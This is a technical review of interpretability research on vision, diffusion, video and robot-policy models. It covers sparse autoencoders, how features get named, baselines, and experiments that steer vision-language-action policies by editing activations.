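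Games also provided ground truth without manual labeling. In a simulator, researchers can look up where the cheese is, remove it without changing anything else, and record what the agent does next as a label for what it was planning. Atrey and colleagues could refute the tunnel explanation only because they could move the bricks. Bau and colleagues had no simulator for their images and had to rely on a segmentation model's labels. Researchers who probe world models of Atari games can still read positions and scores from the game, but footage of a real kitchen comes with no such record.

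In the maze and Sokoban networks, each position in a layer's grid corresponded to a place on the board, so the experimenters knew where to make an edit. Bush and colleagues say this is unlikely to hold for every agent. They give the example of agents trained in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research, whose networks have no such grid. For those agents, researchers would have to probe all of a layer's activations at once.

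## Sparse dictionaries for images and video, and how features get names

The maze researchers could inspect all 128 channels of their network by eye. This is impractical for an image transformer, which may compute 768 numbers for every patch in each of 12 layers. For years, most researchers also assumed that each number mixed several unrelated properties. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get a long list of separate features that a person could inspect one at a time.

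In a language model, one training sample for an SAE is the activation at one token. For images and video, a sample can cover a patch, a frame, a clip, or one patch across all of a diffusion model's denoising steps. This choice affects which features the SAE can find.

### Patches of a still image

The simplest option is to treat each patch like a word. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this for two image encoders: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They ran each encoder on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, recorded the patch activations at layer 11 of 12, and trained SAEs that expanded each activation's 768 numbers into 24,576 features.

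They also wanted to edit the features. Replacing an activation $x$ with its SAE reconstruction would lose whatever the SAE had failed to capture, so they added the error back after each edit. If $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ holds the original amounts of each feature and $z'$ the edited amounts, the new activation is

$$x' = Dz' + (x - Dz) = x + D(z' - z).$$

The SAE's reconstruction errors cancel out, so turning one feature down only subtracts some of its direction from the activation. This is ordinary steering with a direction taken from the dictionary.

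When they turned down a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Turning down a "sand" feature in DINOv2 changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and hardly changed the labels elsewhere in the picture. Most of their evidence consists of individual images like these. An encoder doesn't label anything itself, so they trained linear classifiers on the encoders' activations to produce the labels. The edits show that those classifiers relied on the features, but they don't show that the encoders do.

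Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with their Prisma toolkit. Each SAE had 49,152 features. In CLIP, over 500 were active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the small language model GPT-2, so explaining what CLIP computes for one patch means naming hundreds of features. SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active features still had some that mixed several concepts. CLIP may have more active features because it divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch has to hold more information. Dividing 500 by that factor of 20 gives 25, which is within the range for GPT-2. Another possible reason is that training recipes borrowed from language models don't suit images.

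### Following a feature through the denoising steps

With a diffusion model, the researcher also has to decide which denoising steps to sample. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trained separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first, middle and last of 50 steps. The model's network, a U-Net, shrinks the image to a small grid and then enlarges it again. Each training sample was what one block added to the activation at one grid position, and the samples came from 200,000 prompts.

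They used these features to predict where objects would appear in the finished image. Even at the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable, the predicted and actual regions had an average IoU of about 0.26 over 5,000 new prompts. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.26 means about 41 percent of each lies inside the other. The predictions improved until about the middle step and then levelled off.

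Tinaz and colleagues tried to edit the layout by confining a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. This worked in the early steps, when the predictions were least accurate, but it took a strong edit, perhaps because a U-Net has connections that bypass the edited block. In the middle steps it failed. In one image, a teacup in the target quarter turned into a book while the original large book stayed where it was. Style edits did work in the middle steps, when adding a "cartoon" feature made the picture look like a cartoon. Adding the feature early changed the layout but didn't produce the cartoon look, and adding it at the end changed only fine texture.

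A researcher who chose the step with the most accurate predictions would therefore find that layout edits no longer work there. The Sokoban agent showed a similar mismatch between layers. In the image model, the likely explanation is that the partly denoised image already contains the layout by the middle step, and the network receives that image again at every later step.

Separate SAEs have no shared list of features, so Tinaz and colleagues had to match features between steps by comparing their labels. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, instead used one SAE for all steps in each of the 28 layers of PixArt, a diffusion transformer. The SAE receives the step number $t$ through a scale and a shift,

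$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t,$$

and they trained it on 80,000 pairs of prompts and images. Adding the step number helped only a little. On validation data, the average cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations (1 is a perfect match in direction) rose from 0.962 to 0.964, and the squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102. Training on a random sixteenth of the tokens had done more for the similarity, raising it from 0.935 to 0.962.

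A sample can also cover the whole denoising process. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six steps and joined the six activations at each grid position into one sample. Neighbouring activations are so alike that a linear prediction from the previous one explains 67 percent of the variance, and an ordinary SAE would spend most of its features on this repetition. They therefore replaced each activation $a_i$ after the first with the part that the previous one doesn't predict:

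$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Suppose an activation is a single number that takes the values 2, 2, 5, 5, and the prediction at each step is the previous value. The SAE then receives 2, 0, 3, 0, so the change from 2 to 5 shows up only at the step where it happened.

To test this, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four steps. A classifier then predicted the step from the change in feature amounts. It was right 45 percent of the time with their SAE and 31 percent with an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequences, where chance is 25 percent. Earlier switches cause bigger changes, so the classifier could use the size of the change to help identify the step. With that clue removed, it was right 54 percent of the time with their SAE and 27 percent with the other. Using the activations themselves, the classifier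 was right 60 percent of the time, so their SAE had lost some of the timing information. Their SAE also explained less of the variance in the original activations than the ordinary SAE, 47 percent compared with 58.

On a diffusion transformer, a classifier given the five most informative features from Yeung and colleagues' SAE was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an SAE built like TIDE and 33 percent by chance. The two SAEs did equally well once the size of the change was removed. Yeung and colleagues can tell when a feature enters the image, but they do not establish what it means or whether it causes anything.

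### Video features that flicker

Researchers looked for concepts in video models before they had SAEs for them. In 2024, Matthew Kowal and colleagues published a method that groups a video transformer's activations into tubes, each following a region across several frames, and then clusters similar tubes from different videos into concepts.

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) began with SAEs trained on single patches. They used DINOv2, applied to 16 frames per clip, and VideoMAE, an encoder trained on video, with 10,000 clips from Something-Something v2, a dataset of short videos of hands doing things such as pushing an object off a table. Their SAEs had 6,144 features and used TopK, which keeps the 64 largest feature activations for each patch and sets the rest to zero.

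With DINOv2, the features flickered between frames. The average correlation between a feature's strength in one frame and in the next was 0.277, compared with 0.435 for the original activations. TopK is probably the main cause. If a feature ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next, it drops to zero even though the picture has barely changed. A feature for a pushing hand might be active in frame 3, missing in frame 4 and back by frame 6, which makes it hard to use for editing a whole clip.

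Dokme and Vishwanath added a training term that rewards the SAE for using similar features at the same position in consecutive frames. This raised the correlation only to 0.299. They raised it to 0.462 by also requiring a fifth of the dictionary to give a usable reconstruction by itself, but the share of variance the SAE explained fell from 45 to 28 percent. A correlation above that of the original activations isn't necessarily an improvement, since the features may be smoothing over real changes in the scene. The method also assumes that objects stay in place. On Kinetics-400, a dataset with more camera movement, a linear probe for actions was 33.3 percent accurate on the original activations, 28.3 percent on ordinary SAE features and 30.5 percent on SAE features trained with the new term.

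### Where a feature's name comes from

An SAE numbers its features, and a person or another model has to name them, usually by looking at the examples that activate each feature most. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's patterned pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. When they searched DINOv2's dictionary for an equivalent, they found a feature that responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. They would have given it the wrong name if they had looked only at the pictures they had chosen.

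The opposite mistake is to trust the strongest examples too much, since they show only the top of a feature's range. In video, they may also have little in common. Dokme and Vishwanath looked at the eight clips that most activated each of 50 top features and counted how many shared the most common action label. The average was 1.36 out of 8, barely above the minimum of 1. The best of their other SAEs, trained to use similar features for neighbouring patches, averaged 1.74. Few of these features could therefore be named after an action in the dataset.

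Looking at examples is slow, so many researchers have another model do it. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate an image in a single step, so activations don't change between steps. For each feature, they averaged the SigLIP 2 representations of patches from the 64 images that activated it most. SigLIP 2 represents images and text in the same space, so a written query can retrieve the feature whose average is closest to it.

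For "red dress", this tends to find features for dresses of any colour. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by searching for the difference between two texts,

$$r = t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress}),$$

where $t$ is SigLIP 2's representation of the text. They then tried 1,000 edits, each of which added one retrieved feature to one object. Searching for the difference raised the average improvement from 21.8 to 30.6 on one generator, SANA-Sprint, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 on the other (in thousandths of SigLIP 2's similarity score). SigLIP 2 both chose the features and judged the results, so anything it can't distinguish would go unnoticed. They also chose the best strength for each edit afterwards, using the same score.

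To check whether a feature has a single meaning, researchers often measure the similarity between the clips that activate it most. The conclusion can depend on which encoder they use to measure similarity. When Dokme and Vishwanath used each encoder to score its own features, VideoMAE got about 0.97 and DINOv2 got 0.32 to 0.37. When they used CLIP instead, every SAE scored 0.67 or 0.68. So VideoMAE's features probably aren't three times as consistent in meaning as DINOv2's, though CLIP's embeddings may not capture the differences that matter here.

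Motion is an obvious example, because CLIP and SigLIP process still images. For a feature that tracks leftward motion, a label from either model would probably be whatever moves left most often in the dataset. Tinaz and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem. They labelled features automatically by running object detectors on 40,000 generated images and giving a feature an object's name if the feature's region overlapped the object's with an IoU above 0.5. The detectors only cover objects, so a person had to look at examples to identify the features for cartoons and paintings.

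Another approach is to start with a word and search for features that match it. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) does this for 20 objects in the image generator SDXL-Turbo, using a segmentation model to mark each object. It looks for the smallest set of features that lets a linear classifier reach 95 percent of the accuracy it gets with the full dictionary. This needs few resources, but it finds only features that match the words someone chose to search for.

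An unsupervised dictionary can turn up things that nobody would have put on a list. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used one with 32,000 features to compare real photographs with generated images. For feature $k$, with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, they calculated

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\big(\text{mean activation}_{\text{generated}} - \text{mean activation}_{\text{real}}\big).$$

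A value of 0.5 means the averages are equal, and a value above 0.9 means the generated average is higher by at least 2.2. Across four generators, the overproduced concepts included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. The missing ones included bird feeders, as well as the white space on documents, which few people would write a prompt to test for.

In simulators and on robots, researchers can name features by comparing them with recorded numbers, such as an object's speed or the opening of a gripper, instead of with captions. This suits continuous quantities, which captions rarely mention. However, some features will match by chance. If an unrelated feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test, a dictionary of 6,144 features will produce about six false matches for each quantity. Quantities also vary together, so a feature can match one while tracking another. In the game Amidar,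 for example, the correlation between saliency and an enemy's distance nearly vanished when Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions directly. The method also can't name a feature for something that nobody recorded.

The last option is to edit the feature and see how the output changes. This is the best check on a name, but it tests what the feature's direction does to later layers, which can differ from what its examples show about what activates it. Xu and colleagues suggest that this difference is why editing a better-matched feature didn't reliably leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Baker tests each set of features both by removing an object from images that contain it and by inserting it into images that don't, because earlier methods had tested only one or the other. A failed removal is ambiguous, since later layers and the prompt can restore the object.

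### Simple baselines

An SAE is worth training only if its features are real and do more than a simpler method would, and there are reasons to doubt both. In language models, two SAEs trained on the same data often share fewer than half their features, which is a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the network's own list of concepts. Bohacek and colleagues chose an archetypal SAE, a variant designed to be more stable, and they also mention overly specific features and edits with little effect as known problems.

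How well an SAE reconstructs a model's activations is a poor guide to the SAE's quality. Dokme and Vishwanath's standard SAE explained only 45 percent of the variance in DINOv2's patch activations, so many features may lie in the part it missed. But one of Xu and colleagues' SAEs explained 99.97 percent while using only 1.5 percent of its features, which makes it nearly useless as a dictionary. Joseph and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions sometimes lowered the model's error, perhaps because the SAE removed noise. This means that the SAE describes a slightly different model from the original.

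As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath froze the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the SAE's encoder. A probe on the resulting features recognised actions with 19.6 percent accuracy, compared with 19.7 percent for a fully trained SAE and 17.4 percent for the original activations. Good classification therefore doesn't show that the learned directions are meaningful, although training them did have an effect, since the random dictionary was much worse at reconstruction. SAE features also found the right clip for a text query 13.0 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for DINOv2's activations. When they converted the features back to the original 768 numbers, the figure fell to 5.4 percent, so most of the gain had come with the larger set of numbers.

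They also tested which features mattered to the action probe by setting some features to zero without retraining the probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy (%) for an ordinary SAE and for one trained with the extra term for consecutive frames.

| Features set to zero | Ordinary SAE, highest-weighted | Ordinary SAE, random | Temporal SAE, highest-weighted | Temporal SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
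| 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 10.9 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 16.3 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

Removing ten features nearly halves the temporal SAE's accuracy, but removing a hundred reduces it less, so the first result isn't strong evidence that those ten carry the information about actions. The probe adds up evidence for and against each action, and removing a few large terms can unbalance the sum. The researchers also added this probe themselves, so the test can't show whether DINOv2 uses these features.

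The obvious baseline for steering is a difference between activations. To compute it, Xu and colleagues generated each image twice, with the original prompt and with one describing the desired change. Steering with this difference scored 38.8 on SANA-Sprint, while a single feature from their best dictionary scored 33.4 and changed slightly more of the surrounding picture. Reaching 86 percent of the baseline's score is a good result for one feature, and it needs no second image. But when the second image is easy to generate, the activation difference gives a better edit without training an SAE.

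### Neurons without a dictionary

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that a network's own neurons are hard to interpret individually. In a transformer, these neurons are the units of the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. Evidence against that belief has been growing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons in language models give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs.

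*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. It argues that most confusing neurons detect one concept that has branched into related ones. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network packs unrelated concepts into one neuron because they rarely occur together. Cammarata's example is a language model neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 percent had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the argument at length on the blog thezvi, along with reactions to it.

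One neuron in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, responds to both cats and cars, and researchers had long cited it as a standard example of superposition. Cammarata looked at the same pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. InceptionV1 turned out to have more than a hundred neurons for poses that cars, dogs and other objects share. If Cammarata is right, the neuron responds to a single feature, which people had failed to name because they were looking for a type of object. SAE features may be misread in the same way when their names come from object detectors or captions.

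Some people at OpenAI welcomed the argument as a historic breakthrough. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, including Leo Gao, who helped develop TopK SAEs. Mowshowitz calls it an important update but warns that it doesn't mean interpretability is about to be solved, and that the 90 percent figure isn't comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 percent.

The figure also depends on how generous the person naming the neurons is. In the CoinRun study, which Cammarata co-wrote, two raters disagreed widely about how many of one agent's features were interpretable. With enough effort, people can find a description that fits almost any set of pictures, so a name like "V shape" needs a test it could fail, such as checking whether the neuron responds to V shapes in images with no cat or car. A neuron in a language model passed something like this test. It responded to "pr", to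 strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali text, and decoding the strings revealed words with "pr".

How far this carries over to current image and video models is unclear. The 90 percent figure is for a language model, and InceptionV1 is not a transformer. Most of the SAEs above decompose the residual stream or what a block adds to it. Each number there is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so readable neurons wouldn't make those numbers readable. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. In vision models, even "rabbit" takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, Goodfire found a group of directions in which the activations move in time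 with the animal, tracking its parts and its position together.

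## First attempts to steer robot policies, 2025 to early 2026

Researchers usually have to name a feature in an image or video model by looking at pictures. Most layers of a vision-language-action model (VLA) come from a model that produced text, so researchers can also name its features using what remains of that model's vocabulary. In 2025 they began using this vocabulary to find and change activations that affect how a robot arm moves.

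### From camera image to motor command

Developers build a VLA by training a vision-language model on recorded robot demonstrations. An image encoder turns each camera image into tokens, and a language model, called the backbone, processes them together with the tokens from the instruction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get movements from the backbone.

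One way to get robot actions from a language model is to represent them as tokens. Developers reassign tokens that the model rarely uses to motor commands. OpenVLA, whose backbone is Llama 2, outputs seven tokens per action, each with 256 possible values. Six control how the gripper moves and turns, and the seventh opens or closes it. OpenVLA receives a new image before it predicts the next action. π0-FAST also outputs action tokens, but it predicts a whole chunk of actions at a time.

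π0 and π0.5 instead have an action expert, a smaller transformer that produces the movements. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, give the details for π0.5. Its backbone, PaliGemma, has 18 layers with 2,048 numbers per token, and the action expert has 18 layers with 1,024. The backbone runs once on the current images and instruction. The action expert starts from noise and uses the backbone's stored results to work out 50 timesteps of movement in 10 denoising steps. In their simulator tests, the robot carried out only the first five timesteps before the model ran again.

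This design limits where an edit can work. Swann and colleagues added random feature directions to different layers of π0.5. Edits to the first action-expert layer they tested moved the arm most. Edits to the last backbone layer had no effect because π0.5 discards that layer's output, as Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026).

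The policy also keeps the backbone's vocabulary. A language model ends with a matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary against the final activation. Because all the layers add to the same residual stream, researchers can apply this matrix to a vector from any layer and see which words score highest, a method called token projection. These words give only a partial vocabulary for describing the policy, because the action expert's outputs aren't words. A backbone vector that projects onto "slow" also doesn't necessarily slow the arm.

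### Reading words off a feed-forward layer

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied token projection to the backbone's feed-forward (MLP) layers. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, the layer's output is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

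They call each $w_i$ a value vector. Value vectors don't depend on the input, so a researcher can name them without running the robot or collecting any data. To steer, Häon and colleagues chose a set $S$ of neurons with related words and clamped their activations to a fixed number $\alpha$:

$$\text{FFN}_{\text{steered}}(x) = \sum_{i \notin S} f_i(x)\, w_i + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the layer has three neurons, with value vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Suppose also that the vocabulary matrix represents "slow" as (−1, 2), "left" as (1, 1) and "cup" as (2, 0). The third value vector's dot products with these are 3, 0 and −2, so it is labelled "slow". If the three activations are 2, 0.5 and 1, the layer's output is (1, 2). Clamping the third activation to 4 changes the output to (−2, 5). Unlike with an ordinary steering vector, the size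 of the change depends on the input. If the "slow" neuron's activation had already been 6, clamping it to 4 would have lowered it.

To see how much of the vocabulary remains after robot training, Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a pattern, which is a lenient test because the other 26 can be unrelated. The two models had similar proportions of meaningful vectors. In π0, the top tokens of one vector included "strong", "tough" and "toughness", and those of another included Spanish first names. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens in every layer and were most common in the last. They concluded that robot training had repurposed less than 25 percent of the neurons to predict actions.

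### Fast, slow, high and low

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tasks. They picked "fast" and "slow" value vectors by hand, in clusters of 10 or 20, and ran each task ten times per setting. The gripper moved 27.73 percent further on average with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and up to 148.54 percent further in some settings. Because the clusters were compared only with each other, the difference could mean that the fast cluster sped the arm up, that the slow one held it back, or both. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, where 0 means no difference, so at least one setting had almost no effect.

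They built the "up" clusters automatically by grouping value vectors with similar top tokens and choosing the group closest to that word. Clamping "up" vectors from the later half of the network moved the gripper by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.007 for the earlier half and 0.098 for clusters drawn from all layers. These figures are for the Y axis, but Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for vertical movement in the same simulator, so it isn't clear that the arm went up.

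The real-robot experiments used π0-FAST on a UR5 arm. π0-FAST had not been trained on data from this setup, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on their own 75 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket, at three heights, and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate, at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. They then clamped six value vectors to 10 and compared the results against those from no intervention, six random vectors and a changed instruction, with ten runs each.

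The "low" cluster produced the lowest movements and the "slow" cluster the slowest. The "high" and "fast" clusters barely differed from no intervention, which the paper suggests may be because the policy's normal movements were already high and fast. The random vectors also had little effect, which makes the "low" result more convincing. The "fast" cluster wasn't purely about speed, because two of its six vectors were about "risk".

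The speed experiment was also weaker than it sounds, because the robot carried out only the unsteered actions. At each step, the computer calculated what each steered version would have done. This allows a fair comparison of predicted speeds, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the steered actions had moved the robot. A slowed arm might have stalled or missed the plate. In the height experiment, the steered actions did move the robot.

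### A gripper feature from a text model

Also in 2025, *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, by Khan, Boskov and colleagues, tried an SAE on Magma, a VLA whose text part is Llama 3. They used an SAE that other researchers had trained on the original Llama 3, which had never controlled a robot, and attached it to layer 25.

They collected pairs of simulated scenes in which only the correct gripper action differed, open or close. For each pair, they subtracted one scene's SAE feature activations from the other's, then used the average difference as a steering vector. Feature 4909 had the largest difference. Amplifying it made the gripper open more often in a task of putting a carrot on a plate, but it also changed the activations of many other features.

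The study covers one task and one two-way choice, in simulation. Each edit also replaced Magma's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which can hurt performance by itself. Jin and colleagues found that substituting unedited reconstructions in OpenVLA lowered the success rate from 68.0 to 34.8 percent at the last layer and to almost zero at three earlier ones, although it did little harm to π0.5. Khan and colleagues do not say whether their unsteered baseline included the reconstruction, so some of the effect they attribute to the gripper direction may have come from reconstruction error.

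### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues started from a measurable behaviour instead of a word. They trained linear probes, which they call observers, on the average of all the backbone's token activations at a given layer. In all four VLAs they tested, the probes explained 81 to 100 percent of the variance in the arm's position, but they predicted its next movement much less accurately. Most of these models receive the arm's position as an input, so it is unsurprising that the probes could recover it. The result is more interesting for OpenVLA, which has to infer the position from a single camera image.

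They then used the probe to decide how much to steer. Let the probe's prediction be $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$ and let the acceptable range run from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$. The smallest change to $h$ that brings the prediction into this range is

$$u = \begin{cases} (y_{\max} - \hat{y})\, w / \|w\|^2 & \text{if } \hat{y} > y_{\max} \\ (y_{\min} - \hat{y})\, w / \|w\|^2 & \text{if } \hat{y} < y_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

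and they add $u$ to every token. With $w$ = (3, 4), $b$ = 0 and $h$ = (2, 1), the prediction is 10. If the upper limit is 5, the change is −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), and the new activation (1.4, 0.2) gives exactly 5. An activation that already gives 4 stays as it is. A fixed steering vector would shift both predictions by the same amount.

The formula guarantees only that the probe's prediction is in range, so they tested whether the robot's behaviour also stayed in range. All of these tests used π0.5 without retraining. In simulation, they required the arm to lift an object by less than 10 cm or by more than 20 cm while carrying it. The controller made the robot meet these limits much more often while keeping task success high. Häon and colleagues' value vectors met the upper limit in about 74 percent of runs and the lower limit in none. But clipping the motor commands also worked well,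 so there is little need to edit activations to enforce a height limit.

A robot's choice of grasp or object is harder to change by clipping a motor command. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice, in 100 simulated runs for the wine bottle and 50 runs on a real robot for each of the others.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified (%) | Changed instruction (%) | Value vectors (%) | Probe-based controller (%) |
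|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by its handle | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not fork, for a blender | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass, not plastic, for an oven | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

These are the strongest steering results of the period, because they come from robots carrying out their own steered actions. The controller added only about 1 percent to the computing time. But for the blender and oven, success meant picking up and handling the chosen object, and the experimenters didn't check whether the robot could finish the task.

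The probes also had an advantage over the value vectors because Buurmeijer and colleagues trained them on the unmodified policy's own runs, labelled with the choice it had made. With 50 runs and a 14 percent handle rate, the mug probe had only about seven examples of a handle grasp. A policy that never made the preferred choice would have provided no examples of it. The probe might have learned something narrower than its label, such as which side of the table the robot was heading for.

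### General and memorised features in π0.5

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA without choosing a behaviour to look for, then tried to work out what the features were. To save storage, they averaged the activations of all tokens at each timestep. Averaging can remove information that a VLA needs to act, but this matters less here because they steered by adding a direction to the original activations rather than replacing them with averages.

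Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable, meaning that each matched a recognisable event or visual state. Most of these features weren't general skills. They call some of them memorised because they stayed active through most of a single episode, or of a few episodes in the same scene. A general feature activates briefly at similar moments in many episodes, such as whenever the gripper closes on something.

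They labelled 15 features of each kind by hand and trained a classifier on four measurements. For models trained on LIBERO, it is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r),$$

where $o$ is the average number of bursts per episode, $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, $a$ is its average strength, $r$ is the relative length of its bursts and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Across four backbone layers of π0.5 trained on LIBERO, the classifier called 188 of 7,175 features general, or 2.6 percent. For π0.5 trained on DROID, a much more varied collection of real robot recordings, it was 719 of 6,649, or 10.8 percent. For OpenVLA it was 0.4 percent.

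These figures probably exaggerate memorisation. One feature was active at the start of 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, whatever the scene or task, and seems to represent the arm's home position. It has one burst per episode, a strength of 0.037 and a relative length of 0.127, so the formula gives it a 27 percent chance of being general. Even if it had been active in every episode, the figure would have been only 37 percent. The classifier therefore tends to label any feature that activates once per episode as memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing models rather than relying on the absolute numbers. But they also trained a separate classifier for DROID, so part of the gap between 2.6 and 10.8 percent could come from differences between the classifiers. Varied training data probably does lead to more general features, as the CoinRun researchers also suspected,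 but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

They steered π0.5 with two general features, testing each on three simulated tasks. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is lined up above an object, just before a grasp. When they turned it up, the robot went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries something to its destination. When they turned it up, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, and in one task it ran into the basket and pushed it aside. Both edits made the robot fail, which random damage to the model might also do. But random damage is unlikely to send an empty gripper to the right destination in three different tasks, so feature 1902 probably does help direct the robot there.

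Many other features with equally clear patterns had little effect, or an unpredictable one. Swann and colleagues suggest that a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it, or that later processing in the action expert changes its effect. When Jin and colleagues switched off single features in π0.5, success hardly changed for features in the backbone but usually fell to almost zero for top-ranked features in the action expert.

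### Choosing a concept or discovering one

Researchers who choose the behaviour first know what would count as success. Buurmeijer and colleagues could report that the robot took the mug by its handle in 74 percent of runs because they had decided in advance to look for handle grasps. Swann and colleagues had to describe each feature from examples and then judge whether the steered robot's behaviour matched the description, so they could more easily interpret the results generously. But their approach can find features that few people would have thought to train a probe for, such as "lined up above the object, about to grasp".

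Swann and colleagues recommend linear probes when labels are available and SAEs for exploration. They reject reading the feed-forward weights directly because the weights often mix concepts. Häon and colleagues agreed that SAEs might separate concepts better, but avoided them because they need a lot of data and robot data is scarce. Their own clusters had the problem Swann and colleagues describe, since a "slow" cluster could combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Cammarata's argument that most neurons have one main function would be a reason to use value vectors, but a neuron with a clear function can still have little effect on the arm.

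A third option is to try features and keep the ones that work. Jin and colleagues scaled a few action-expert features in π0.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. They selected one feature for its high ranking, and amplifying it by half raised the lift by 7.2 cm, with success in all 20 trials. Another feature, drawn at random, raised the lift by 6.1 cm on a different task, with success in all 30 trials. A useful control can apparently be found without interpretation, but with few features tested on two tasks, it's hard to know how often.

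A direction may not work equally well in every situation, however researchers find it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a variant of OpenVLA to compare fixed directions with directions recalculated for each state of the robot. The recalculated directions changed the height of the gripper or a mug by about 10 to 13 mm the intended way, while the fixed ones changed it by 2 to 4 mm the wrong way.

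### Steering compared with a new instruction

The obvious alternative to steering a VLA is to ask for the behaviour in the instruction. Häon and colleagues found that steering their UR5 arm had a larger effect than adding words to the instruction. But their instructions were phrases like "slow safe place seal on blue plate", and nothing in the fine-tuning data linked such words with speed. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, changing the instruction raised the rate of handle grasps from 14 to 46 percent, a larger increase than the value vectors produced. Performance on the blender choice fell from 52 to 40 percent, but with 50 runs that drop could easily be chance.

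The closest comparison is an earlier study of π0, *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025). For each task, Li averaged the activations of the instruction's tokens at every layer over 20 demonstrations and called the result a text latent. Adding it to the activations while π0 ran with a blank instruction raised success from 16–28 percent to 81–94 percent, depending on the task set. Writing stored activations into every step of an episode like this is close to injection, which Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used on a much larger scale in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*.

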